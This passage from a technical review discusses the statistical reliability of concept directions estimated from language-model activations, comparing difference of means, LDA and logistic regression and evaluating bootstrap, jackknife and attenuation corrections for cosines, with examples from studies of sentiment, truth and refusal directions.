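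Loureiro and colleagues solved them for two to five classes with a very small penalty. The classification error, plotted against the number of prompts per dimension, had a cusp where the samples stop being separable. They describe the curve as similar to double descent, in which more data can temporarily make a model worse. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed closely. For two classes with equal variances, the error depends only on the cosine with δ, so the cosine must also have a cusp there. Adding prompts near that point may therefore not make a weakly penalized direction more reliable.

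Using only each class's mean and covariance, their theory also predicted the errors of logistic regression on images of digits and clothing. This agreement on images with 784 coordinates doesn't establish that the theory would be as accurate for a language model's activations.

Logistic-regression weights are also noisiest along low-variance axes. Huang and Zeng (2024), in *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture*, study a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. After a correction for the penalty's effect, the weights equal a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ plus noise with covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, as in LDA. They derived this with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and checked their predictions in simulations.

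### A penalty reduces noise and moves the target

A penalty keeps LDA from dividing by variances close to zero. For equal variances, *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives the penalty's exact effect on ridge LDA in the limit of large N and d. The cosine with the target is √R_means times a factor that rises from √(1 − d/N) without a penalty (α = 0) to 1 with a very heavy one. With 10,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, the factor is 0.77 at α = 0, 0.83 at α = 0.1 and 0.96 at α = 1.

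The penalty has no drawback in this case because LDA and the difference of means estimate the same direction. Loureiro and colleagues likewise find that, for logistic regression with balanced classes and equal variances, the classification error approaches its optimum as the penalty grows without limit. The best penalty was finite when they used ridge regression on two classes with different variances, and when they used logistic regression on the image data.

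When variances differ between axes, the penalty also moves the target (the ridge LDA direction with unlimited data) from the LDA direction towards the difference of means. The table extends the two-coordinate example to 4,096 coordinates, half with variance 1 and half with variance 9, where the class means differ by the same amount in every coordinate. It gives expected cosines for Gaussian activations and 10,000 prompts, ignoring errors in the class means.

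| α | Target with LDA direction | Between halves | Spearman–Brown prediction | Between full samples | Full-sample estimate with LDA direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.82 |

Each increase in the penalty brings the directions estimated from independent samples closer together. The estimate is nearest to the LDA direction at α = 1 and moves away from it at heavier penalties. At α = 50, two samples give almost identical directions, but both lie about 35° from the LDA direction. A researcher who chose the penalty by split-half agreement would always pick the heaviest one and end up with the difference of means.

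The Spearman–Brown formula works well in the lower rows, because the penalty keeps the half-sample fits away from the point where S loses its inverse. It is still not exact, partly because the average direction itself changes with the sample size. In a finite sample, ridge LDA with penalty α points on average along the target for a larger penalty κ, which solves

α = κ · (1 − tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]/N).

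At α = 5, κ is 5.9 with 10,000 prompts and 7.0 with 5,000, so the half-samples estimate a slightly different direction from the full sample. In logistic regression, the shift can be larger if the software sums the loss over prompts, because the penalty is then twice as strong relative to the loss in a half-sample.

### Reproducibility of the two estimators in language models

Said and colleagues compared the split-half agreement of the difference of means and logistic regression on the same sentiment data, using the same layers and the same 20 divisions of the 15 evaluation topics for both. They standardized each half-sample's activations before fitting the logistic regression, then converted the weights back to the original coordinates.

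The difference of means was more reproducible than logistic regression in all 23 available combinations of model, language and averaging method. The table gives the results for native text and the final token, with the difference of means before the slash and logistic regression after it.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.11 / −0.02 |
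| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.12 |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.13 |

The gaps across all 23 combinations ranged from 0.09 to 0.54, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 17 of them. Five of the six exceptions were for Yoruba, where neither estimator had high agreement. The combinations reuse the same topics in several models, so the 23 tests are far from independent.

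Each half contained only 56 or 64 messages, far fewer than the number of coordinates, so the training sets were almost certainly separable and only the penalty kept the weights finite. Said and colleagues used the same penalty setting for every model. A heavier penalty would probably have raised the agreement of the logistic-regression directions, as it does for ridge LDA, but it would also have changed their targets.

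The choice of layer also favored the difference of means. Said and colleagues selected each layer by that estimator's agreement on the other ten topics, and they did not repeat the comparison at layers selected for logistic regression. Standardization also adds noise, because a standard deviation estimated from about 60 messages is uncertain. The results are good evidence that a common way of fitting logistic regression gives much less reproducible directions than the difference of means on small samples, but they do not show how much of the gap would remain with a better penalty.

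### Adding random examples does not remove all the error

In image models, researchers often compute a concept direction by training a classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, from randomly chosen examples. They call this direction a concept activation vector. Random examples are easy to collect, but someone has to label the concept examples, and a widely used image dataset has only about 50 per concept.

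Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how these vectors vary with the choice of random examples. They hold the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. Under some technical conditions, they prove that the weights of a penalized logistic regression converge to a fixed vector, with approximately Gaussian errors whose covariance falls as 1/N. They prove similar results for the difference of means and for support vector machines.

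Their experiments covered images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. The text models included a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random examples and summed the variances of the coordinates. The sum fell roughly as 1/N for every type of data and every estimator. The layer, the penalty and the optimizer mainly changed the size of the variance at a given N.

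But the fixed vector in the theorem still depends on the n concept examples. As N grows, the fitted probability that any one example belongs to the concept tends to zero, and in that limit the concept examples affect the logistic fit only through their mean. Adding random examples cannot correct an error in that mean. For the difference of means with n = 50 and equal covariances, raising N from 10 to 300 cuts the random examples' contribution to the noise term by a factor of 30, but the whole noise term by a factor of only about 5. At N = 300, the concept examples account for 86% of the remaining squared error, and repeated draws of random examples would not reveal that part.

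Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows. On the tabular data, it had the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time. Part of this advantage comes from speed. They cite a finding that it runs about 46 times faster than logistic regression. They also do not divide the variance by the squared length of the vector, so a heavily penalized classifier has a small variance because its weight vector is short, even if its direction is no more reliable. Comparing the reliability of directions would require the cosine between estimates, each made from new concept examples as well as new random ones.

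## Bootstrap and jackknife intervals for a cosine

A reported cosine comes from one sample of prompts, and another sample would give a different value. Researchers often measure this variation with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing prompts at random from the original sample. But when the directions are noisy, the bootstrap can give an interval that lies entirely below the cosine computed from the original sample.

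### Resampling by unit

To bootstrap a cosine, a researcher draws sampling units with replacement until the resample has as many units as the original sample, keeping each unit's prompts together. Some units are drawn repeatedly and others not at all, so a large resample contains about 63% of the original units. The researcher then recomputes both directions and takes their cosine. If the two layers used the same prompts, both directions must come from the same resample to preserve the correlation between their errors. The researcher repeats this at least a thousand times, and the percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled cosines.

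Resampling the wrong unit understates the noise. In the earlier example of 25 topics with four pairs each, the noise term was 0.8, half from topics and half from pairs. Resampling whole topics adds about that much noise. Resampling single pairs adds only about 0.5, because it treats the 100 pairs as if each had its own topic, which cuts the topics' contribution from 0.4 to 0.1.

### Why resampling lowers the cosine

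The bootstrap treats the estimated direction û as if it were the target. A resample gives û* = û + e*, where the new error e* has an expected squared length of about T, the same as the error already in û. The expected squared length of û* is therefore about |u|² + 2T. With independent errors at the two layers, resampling leaves the average inner product unchanged but makes both vectors longer, so the cosine falls:

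average bootstrap cosine ≈ ĉ / √((2 − R_u)(2 − R_v)),

where ĉ is the cosine between the original estimates.

In the two-layer example, with 100 prompts per class and separate prompts for each layer, the cosine between the targets is 0.80 and the expected estimate is 0.57. The reliabilities are 0.55 and 0.92, so the bootstrap cosines average 0.45. Their standard deviation is about 0.011, which gives a percentile interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.47. This interval contains neither the cosine between the targets nor the estimate itself, and taking more resamples would make its endpoints more precise without correcting the error.

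The bias is small for reliable directions. If both reliabilities are 0.95, the bootstrap average is about 5% below the estimate. The bias may also be hard to notice if a few coordinates account for most of the variance. The resampled cosines then scatter more widely, so the interval may include the estimate even though they are still centered too low.

When both layers use the same prompts, resampling adds error that the two layers share, as well as making the estimated vectors longer. If the errors at the two layers have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the expected estimate in the example is 0.66 and the bootstrap average is 0.61. This gap is smaller than when the errors have a cosine of 0, because each resample pulls the estimated cosine towards the cosine of the errors.

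### Comparing the remedies

The basic bootstrap interval reflects the percentile interval around the estimate. It assumes that the resampled cosines differ from the estimate by as much as the estimate differs from the true cosine. In the example, this gives an interval of 0.66 to 0.70, which is closer to the true cosine of 0.80 than the percentile interval is, but still too low. Sampling noise lowered the cosine by 0.23, from 0.80 to 0.57, while resampling lowered it by only another 0.11, because the same amount of noise lowers the cosine less when noise has already lengthened the vector.

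Bias-corrected percentile intervals shift the percentiles by an amount that depends on the share of resampled cosines below the estimate. Here the estimate is about ten standard deviations above the bootstrap average, so that share is practically 100%. This makes the shift infinite and the interval undefined.

The jackknife leaves out one unit at a time instead of drawing a whole new sample. In the example, a unit can be one prompt from each class at each layer, which makes 100 units. Leaving one out raises the noise term by only 1%, so the recomputed cosines stay close to the estimate. With θ₍₋ⱼ₎ for the cosine without unit j, θ̄ for the average of these cosines and m for the number of units, the standard error is

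SE = √[ ((m − 1)/m) · Σⱼ (θ₍₋ⱼ₎ − θ̄)² ].

In the example it is about 0.009, close to the true standard deviation of 0.008. The interval of 0.55 to 0.59 describes how the cosine would vary between samples of this size. It does not contain the true cosine of 0.80, because the attenuation is the same in every such sample. The jackknife can also estimate the bias by multiplying the small drop in the average cosine by m − 1. Adding this back raises the estimate from 0.57 to 0.72, which is still too low.

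An interval for the cosine between the targets has to start from the corrected cosine, which subtracts the noise term T from each squared length. When this cosine is bootstrapped, each resample's squared length contains T twice, so subtracting it once gives a resampled average of 0.57, the same as the original uncorrected estimate. Subtracting it twice raises the average to 0.80 but makes the interval about three times too wide. This is because the resampled errors are all combinations of the same 200 prompts, so their squared length varies more than it would across new samples. At the weak layer, its standard deviation is about 8, compared with about 2 for errors from new samples.

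The jackknife works better in this example when applied to the corrected cosine. Each recomputation subtracts the noise term for its own sample size, so the values center on 0.80. The jackknife standard error is about 0.015, compared with a true standard deviation of 0.012.

| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Bias-corrected percentile bootstrap | Undefined |
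| Jackknife | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Percentile bootstrap of the corrected cosine, subtracting T once | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| Percentile bootstrap of the corrected cosine, subtracting T twice | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Jackknife of the corrected cosine | 0.77 to 0.83 |

These calculations are approximate and assume a typical sample with equal variance in every coordinate. If the target is so short that its estimated squared length is sometimes negative, the corrected cosine is undefined in some resamples, and none of the last three methods is dependable.

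### Resampling a fitted direction

For the difference of means, the bootstrap estimates the noise in each coordinate fairly accurately, but it becomes unreliable when the researcher combines thousands of coordinates into a cosine. For LDA, it can misestimate even the noise in a single weight.

The closest evidence comes from linear regression, which is relevant because a least-squares fit to the class labels gives the LDA direction. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) asked only whether resampling gives a good confidence interval for one regression coefficient, which they call the minimum one can require of the method. They simulated ideal data, without outliers or dependence, using 500 observations and up to 250 predictors.

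Two standard forms of the bootstrap gave inaccurate intervals, one too wide and the other too narrow. The first resamples whole observations, as a researcher would resample prompts with their labels. With half as many predictors as observations, its 95% intervals almost never missed the true coefficient, because they were about 80% wider than necessary for least squares. The second keeps the predictors fixed and resamples the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted values. A model with many predictors fits some of the noise, which makes the residuals too small, so these intervals missed the true coefficient about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

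The jackknife also overstated the variance. El Karoui and Purdom prove that, for least squares with Gaussian predictors, it does so by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n), where p is the number of predictors and n the number of observations. Multiplying the variance estimate by 1 − p/n corrected the intervals in simulations with Gaussian predictors but helped little when some observations had much larger predictor values than others. Adjusting how often the bootstrap repeats each observation gave accurate intervals, but the right adjustment depends on the distribution of the predictors, and a small error in the adjustment could make the bootstrap overstate the variance by 30%. They describe the results of bias-corrected intervals as erratic.

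For an LDA direction from 10,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the jackknife factor would be 1.69 if the theorem carried over. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes continuous outcomes and class labels are discrete. The bootstrap has a further problem because it repeats prompts, and repeats add nothing to the rank of the covariance matrix. A resample of 10,000 contains only about 6,300 different prompts. If the original sample has fewer than about 6,500 prompts, a typical resample has fewer different prompts than coordinates, so its covariance matrix has no inverse even if the original matrix does. A ridge penalty makes the matrix invertible but does not correct the size of the resampled noise.

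### Stability figures for pure noise

Researchers often report the average cosine between a direction and its resampled versions instead of an interval. This average can be high even if the classes do not differ, because the original and resampled directions come from overlapping data.

Suppose the target is zero, so the full-sample direction is just its error e. A bootstrap direction is e plus a new error of about the same length, nearly perpendicular to e. Its angle with the full-sample direction is therefore about 45°, which gives a cosine of about 0.71. Two bootstrap directions share e but have different new errors, so their cosine is about 0.5.

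A subset of m units drawn without replacement from n has an expected cosine of √(m/n) with the full sample. Two such subsets that share k units have an expected cosine of k/m with each other.

| Comparison | Expected cosine for pure noise |
|---|---|
| Two disjoint halves | 0 |
| Two bootstrap directions | 0.50 |
| Bootstrap direction and full sample | 0.71 |
| Random half and full sample | 0.71 |
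| Two training sets in five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
| Two random subsets of 80% | 0.80 |
| 99 units out of 100 and full sample | 0.995 |

A cosine of 0.8 between directions estimated from random 80% subsets is therefore no evidence that the direction is stable, though the same cosine from disjoint halves would be strong evidence.

### Convergence curves in Llama 2

The convergence curves in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compare directions computed from small subsets with a reference direction computed from 500 pairs, which include those subsets. Because of this overlap, even pure noise would give an expected cosine of 0.17 with 15 pairs, 0.45 with 100 and 0.55 with 150. Most datasets exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs, so their directions are clearly more than noise.

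The height of such a curve is stronger evidence than its shape, because a curve for pure noise would also rise steadily and would reach exactly 1 at 500 pairs, where the subset and the reference are the same. Comparing each subset with the remaining pairs avoids this problem, since the expected cosine for pure noise would then be zero at every subset size. For a dataset with a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs, comparing those pairs with the other 350 would give about 0.90.

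The error bars in the thesis show the standard deviation over 25 random subsets of the same 500 pairs. Two subsets of 150 share 45 pairs on average, so they vary less than samples of 150 new pairs would, and at 500 pairs the error bars would be zero. The error bars show how much the choice of subset matters, but not how much the reference would change with another 500 pairs. The thesis used 250 pairs per direction for its steering experiments, which would give a reliability of about 0.91 for the same dataset.

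The thesis also reports that datasets whose directions converge faster tend to be easier to steer. It had already found that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs agree more closely with the average direction. The convergence result adds little independent evidence, because the speed of convergence largely reflects the same agreement. The agreement measure also involves shared data, since each pair contributes to the average it is compared with, but with 250 pairs this overlap alone would give a cosine of only √(1/250), or about 0.06.

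### A bootstrap of refusal directions

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: imitation of example answers, imitation of answers that include reasoning about safety, and preference optimization (training on preferred and rejected answers). They computed the refusal direction at each layer as a difference of means from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then compared the directions from different training methods by their cosine.

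Nguyen and colleagues resampled the harmful and harmless prompts to check stability. The bootstrap cosines were above 0.9, except in the early to middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. They describe the directions as highly stable overall.

They describe the procedure as "64 iterations" out of 256 prompts, without specifying how many prompts each resample contained or whether they compared the resampled directions with the original or with one another. If "64 iterations" means 64 repetitions, each resample probably had the usual 256 prompts per class, but the phrase could also mean resamples of 64 prompts. The estimated reliability of the full-sample direction depends heavily on these details. The table assumes sampling with replacement.

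| Prompts per class in each resample | Compared with | Pure noise | R if cosine is 0.9 | R if cosine is 0.8 | R if cosine is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Full sample | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.44 | about 0 |
| 256 | Another resample | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 64 | Full sample | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 64 | Another resample | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A bootstrap cosine of 0.7 in Qwen3-8B could therefore come from a fairly reliable direction or from pure noise. The paper also bootstraps its ranking of the model components that matter most for refusal, and there it compares each resample's ranking with the original. If it bootstrapped the directions the same way, one of the two "Full sample" rows applies. A paper that reports a bootstrap cosine should give the resample size and say what each resample was compared with, because readers need both to convert the cosine to a reliability.

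Nguyen and colleagues relate the lower values in Qwen3-8B to how the model computes refusal in layers where language understanding is still forming. A simpler explanation is that the difference between classes in those layers is small relative to the scatter within classes. For two of the three training methods, the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B is longest at layers 22 to 30, and for the third its length rises gradually through the network. However, these lengths are relative to the average length of the activations, whereas reliability depends on the scatter within classes.

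Low reliability would also affect the paper's main comparison. In Qwen3-8B, the directions from imitation and preference optimization become more similar again in the middle layers. If reliability rises over the same layers, the estimated cosine would rise even if the angle between the true directions stayed the same. All the directions came from the same prompts, so shared error could also have raised the cosines.

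### Copies of a prompt in both halves

Combining the bootstrap with split halves can make an unreliable direction look reliable. To get an interval for the split-half agreement r, a researcher might resample all the prompts and then divide the resample into halves. Many prompts appear more than once in the resample, and their copies can land in different halves. The halves then share error, but the method requires their errors to be independent.

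Each half is in effect a separate bootstrap sample of half the original size. The expected cosine between them is

(|u|² + T) / (|u|² + 3T),

which is 1/3 for pure noise. At the weak layer of the two-layer example it is 0.53, while the correct split-half agreement is 0.38. The Spearman–Brown formula would turn 0.53 into a reliability of 0.69 instead of 0.55. For pure noise it would give 0.5.

Dividing the original prompts first and resampling within each half keeps all copies of a prompt in the same half, but it brings back the downward bias. Each half then has a resampling error as large as its sampling error, which lowers the expected cosine at the weak layer to 0.23. The jackknife avoids both problems by leaving out one unit at a time.

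### Leaving out one topic at a time

Said and colleagues use this approach for their sentiment directions. They remove one of the 15 evaluation topics, with all four of its pairs, and recompute the split-half agreement. They keep the other topics in the same halves as in the original 100 divisions, so that new random divisions don't add variation. After repeating this for every topic, they apply the jackknife formula with m = 15. The 95% interval extends 2.14 standard errors to either side of the estimate, where 2.14 is the critical value from Student's t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom.

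Said and colleagues use the bootstrap only for classification accuracy, resampling topics while keeping the trained classifier fixed. The direction does not change between resamples, so resampling adds no error to it. For English in Gemma 4 E4B, the classifier made no mistakes, so every resample had an accuracy of 100% and the interval had zero width. They caution that this does not prove perfect accuracy on new text.

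The jackknife also gives intervals for cosines between directions from different texts. Besides the native messages, the data include translations of the English messages and versions of the native messages translated into English and back. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, using the final token, the direction from native text had a cosine of 0.89 with the direction from text translated into English and back, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.95. Its cosine with the direction from human translations was 0.46, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.97. The second interval is so wide that the data are compatible with translation changing the direction substantially or hardly at all.

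One unusual topic could produce an interval this wide. If leaving out any one of the other 14 topics gave the same cosine, leaving out the unusual one would have to change the cosine by about 0.25. Plotting the 15 recomputed values would show whether this happened. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E4B, with activations averaged over tokens, the corresponding interval was −0.83 to 0.99, which covers almost the entire range of possible cosines.

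Said and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data in seven settings with 16, 64 or 1,536 dimensions. The settings included weak and strong signals, unequal variances, correlated noise and noise with frequent extreme values. In each setting they generated 300 datasets and counted how often the 95% interval contained the reference value. Coverage ranged from 93.3% to 99.7%. With 300 datasets, chance alone can move observed coverage by about 2.5 percentage points, so 93.3% is consistent with the intended 95%. The intervals with 99.7% coverage were wider than necessary.

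The intervals are computed with the chosen layer held fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing it. They also leave out variation between writers that the 15 topics do not capture. Said and colleagues did not test coverage for logistic-regression weights, although they used the same jackknife to compare logistic regression with the difference of means. If the jackknife overstates the variance of these weights, as it does in El Karoui and Purdom's regressions, the evidence for the differences whose intervals excluded zero is stronger than the intervals suggest. But that result may not apply, because those regressions had more observations than predictors, while each half of the sentiment data had far fewer messages than coordinates.

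## Correcting a cosine for attenuation

Sampling noise lowers a cosine by a predictable amount, so a researcher who has measured the noise can estimate the cosine between the targets. The researcher can divide the observed cosine by the noise ceiling, subtract the noise from each vector's squared length, or take dot products only between vectors from separate halves of the data. All three methods estimate the same number when the errors at the two layers are independent. But comparisons between layers usually compute both directions from the same prompts, and dividing by the ceiling can then give an estimate of 1.02 when the true cosine is 0.80.

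### Dividing by the noise ceiling

The expected cosine between two estimates is cos(u, v) · √(R_u R_v), so

corrected cosine = cos(û, v̂) / √(R_u R_v).

In the two-layer example, with separate prompts for each layer, the observed cosine is 0.57 and the ceiling is 0.71. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.80, the true value.

Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). According to the Personality Project, he proposed measuring each of two quantities at least twice, correlating the repeated measurements to find each quantity's reliability, and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities.

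Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that the formula assumes that, among the two true values and their two errors, only the true values may be correlated with each other. For concept directions, the errors must therefore be nearly perpendicular to both targets and to each other. High dimension usually makes a random error nearly perpendicular to the targets, but it does not make two errors perpendicular to each other if they come from the same prompts.

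The repeated measurements must also measure the same thing with equal noise. Personality Project points out that two measurements are too few to test this, while four are enough. Spearman (1910) reports that critics had come to accept the formula for truly accidental errors but doubted that it suited psychology, because practice or fatigue may make a person's second test measure something different from the first. Splitting a prompt set at random avoids this problem, because the halves then differ only by chance. The objection would apply if a different writer had written each half.

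The cosine and the reliabilities must refer to the same sample size. Dividing the full-sample cosine of 0.57 by the agreement between half-samples, without the Spearman–Brown step, gives 1.00 instead of 0.80. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of individual attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), has this mismatch in its corrected correlations, so it treats them as a diagnostic rather than as calibrated estimates.

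Sometimes only one of the two vectors needs correcting. Moss (2022), in *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation*, distinguishes the correlation between two true scores from the correlation between a true score and an estimate. Suppose a researcher already steers a model with the estimated layer-10 direction and wants to know how close that vector is to the layer-20 target. The error at layer 10 is part of the vector being compared, so the researcher divides the cosine only by √R_v, which gives 0.59.

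### Subtracting the noise

For a difference of means, the squared length of each estimate exceeds that of its target by T on average. Subtracting the excess gives

corrected cosine = û·v̂ / √((|û|² − T_u)(|v̂|² − T_v)).

In the example, û·v̂ averages 240, |û|² averages 181.9, |v̂|² averages 981.9 and both noise terms are 81.9. Subtracting the noise terms from the squared lengths leaves 100 and 900, so the corrected cosine is 240/√(100 × 900) = 0.80.

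Subtraction is the same calculation as dividing by the ceiling if the researcher estimates R_u as (|û|² − T_u)/|û|². The two methods differ only when the reliabilities come from split halves. Subtraction uses the whole sample and does not require Gaussian activations or equal variances, but it needs a formula for T, and there is no simple one for LDA or logistic regression.

If both layers use the same prompts, the numerator also contains noise. Its expected size is

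T_uv = tr Σ_uv · (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻),

where Σ_uv is the within-class covariance between activations at one layer and activations at the other. Its trace adds up how strongly each coordinate at layer 10 varies with the same coordinate at layer 20. A researcher can estimate T_uv from the activations and subtract it from û·v̂.

### Multiplying across halves

The noise in |û|² comes from multiplying an error by itself. This product, e·e, is always positive and averages T. If û₁ and û₂ come from separate halves of the sample, their product contains e₁·e₂ instead, which averages zero because the errors are independent. The same reasoning applies to the product of a layer-10 direction from one half and a layer-20 direction from the other. Using only such products gives the cross-half cosine,

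û₁·v̂₂ / √((û₁·û₂)(v̂₁·v̂₂)).

Each half-sample has twice the noise of the full sample, but the extra noise does not affect the expected value of any of the three products. The method therefore needs neither the Spearman–Brown formula nor an expression for T.

Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare patterns of brain activity. Measurement noise makes two measured patterns differ even when the true patterns are identical, so the measured distance between them is too large on average. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) estimate the squared distance by multiplying the difference measured in one scanner run by the difference measured in another. When the true patterns are identical, these estimates average zero, so some of them are negative.

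Their simulations show how shared noise can bias an ordinary comparison. They generated data for four experimental conditions that had no true differences, but the noise in neighboring conditions had a correlation of 0.15. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Comparisons based on ordinary distances favored the model that grouped neighbors in 76.8% of the simulations. Comparisons based on products across runs favored each model half the time.

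Removing the bias increases the variance. With M separate parts of the data, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise is M/(M − 1) times as large as for the ordinary estimate. That is a doubling for two halves and almost no increase for a hundred parts. A researcher can get most of this gain by averaging over many splits:

1. Divide the sampling units into halves, using the same division at both layers, so that û₁ and v̂₂ have no prompts in common.
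2. Compute the four directions without rescaling them to length 1.
3. Compute û₁·û₂, v̂₁·v̂₂ and the average of û₁·v̂₂ and û₂·v̂₁.
4. Repeat with new divisions, averaging each of the three products separately.
5. Divide once, at the end.

For contrast pairs, averaging over every possible division gives exactly the average product between different pairs. Subtracting T_u, T_v and T_uv gives the same result if they are estimated from the sample covariances. The two methods are therefore the same for a difference of means, but the cross-half version also applies to other estimators.

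When all coordinates have the same variance, using both cross products matters more than using many splits. In the two-layer example with shared prompts and a cosine of 0.8 between the two layers' errors, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.015 with one split and only û₁·v̂₂. Averaging in û₂·v̂₁ lowers it to 0.009, and then averaging over all splits lowers it to 0.008.

The three products are unbiased, but their ratio is not exactly unbiased. In the two-layer example, the remaining bias in the cross-half cosine is under 0.001. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that centered kernel alignment, a popular measure of similarity between neural networks, has no unbiased estimator. Like a cosine, it divides an inner product by two lengths. The corresponding squared distance does have an unbiased estimator, which for concept directions is û₁·û₂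 + v̂₁·v̂₂ − 2û₁·v̂₂. However, the squared distance is less useful between layers because it also grows when the target becomes longer without changing direction.

### When both layers use the same prompts

Let q be the expected value of e·f divided by √(T_u T_v). This error correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the errors at the two layers are always proportional. The expected cosine is then

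cos(û, v̂) ≈ cos(u, v) · √(R_u R_v) + q · √((1 − R_u)(1 − R_v)).

Sampling noise still shrinks the true cosine, but shared error adds a second term that depends on how unreliable both directions are. The table applies the formula to the two-layer example, where the true cosine is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.71.

| Error correlation | Observed cosine | Divided by the ceiling | Cross-half cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
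| 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

At an error correlation of 0.8, the observed cosine of 0.72 is closer to the true value than the corrected cosine of 1.02. The true angle is 37°, but a researcher who divided by the ceiling would conclude that the direction had not turned.

Shared error can also create similarity between unrelated directions. Suppose two layers have perpendicular target directions, each estimated with the weak layer's reliability (0.55), and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The observed cosine would be 0.36, and dividing it by the ceiling would raise it to 0.66.

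One can see how much error two directions share by comparing their cosine within the same half with their cosine across halves. In the example with an error correlation of 0.8, the cosine between û₁ and v̂₁ is 0.70, while the cosine between û₁ and v̂₂ is 0.45. All four vectors come from samples of the same size, so the difference is due only to shared error.

Two concept directions can have correlated errors even if they share only some of their prompts. If a researcher computes both directions by subtracting the mean of the same neutral class, the error in that mean enters both. When all the classes have the same size and covariance, this alone gives an error correlation of 0.5. If one direction adds the shared class and the other subtracts it, the correlation is −0.5, and the shared error lowers the cosine.

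Comparing a model with its quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits, is a nearly extreme case of shared sampling error. Varshney computed refusal directions from the same 89 prompts per class in a full-precision model and an 8-bit copy, and found a cosine of 0.9999. Directions from two independent samples of that size would have an expected cosine of only 0.991, even within one model. The 8-bit copy has almost the same activations for each prompt, so its direction has almost the same sampling error. Varshney also points out that rounding adds variation from prompt to prompt that only the quantized model has. The expected cosine for an unchanged direction is therefore between the split-half value and 1.

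The effect can be small when the estimates are reliable. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) computed a truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as citizenship or official language, in 14 small language models, then correlated the matrices of cosines between these directions across models. For the two most reliable models, the correlation was 0.035 higher (standard error 0.016) when both used the same sentences than when they used different random samples. Vicidomini therefore takes the comparison between different samples as the main result.

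### Native, translated and back-translated text

Said and colleagues compared sentiment directions from native Hausa and Yoruba text with those from translated and back-translated versions of their data. The translations from English include a human and a machine version. All comparisons use the layer selected on native text and the same 15 evaluation topics.

For each comparison, Said and colleagues also calculated an attenuation reference, the noise ceiling √(R_u R_v), estimating each reliability from split halves. The table, which uses the final token's activation, gives the cosine with the native direction before the slash and the reference after it.

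| Model and language | Machine-translated from English | Translated into English and back |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, Hausa | 0.52 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Hausa | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa | 0.38 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| AfroLlama, Hausa | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.44 / 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Yoruba | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.50 |
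| Gemma 4 12B, Yoruba | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.29 |
| AfroLlama, Yoruba | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.47 |

The cosines for the back-translated directions exceeded the reference in every row and in the seven other combinations, which averaged activations over tokens. In nine of the 15 cases, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The reference is the expected cosine for identical targets, so independent errors could produce this pattern only by chance.

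Shared content is the likely cause. Each back-translated message comes from a native message, so it keeps most of that message's situation and much of its wording. If the native sample happens to contain unusually long complaints, the back-translated sample will too, and both directions will contain the same error. Said and colleagues caution that the high cosines do not independently confirm the native directions.

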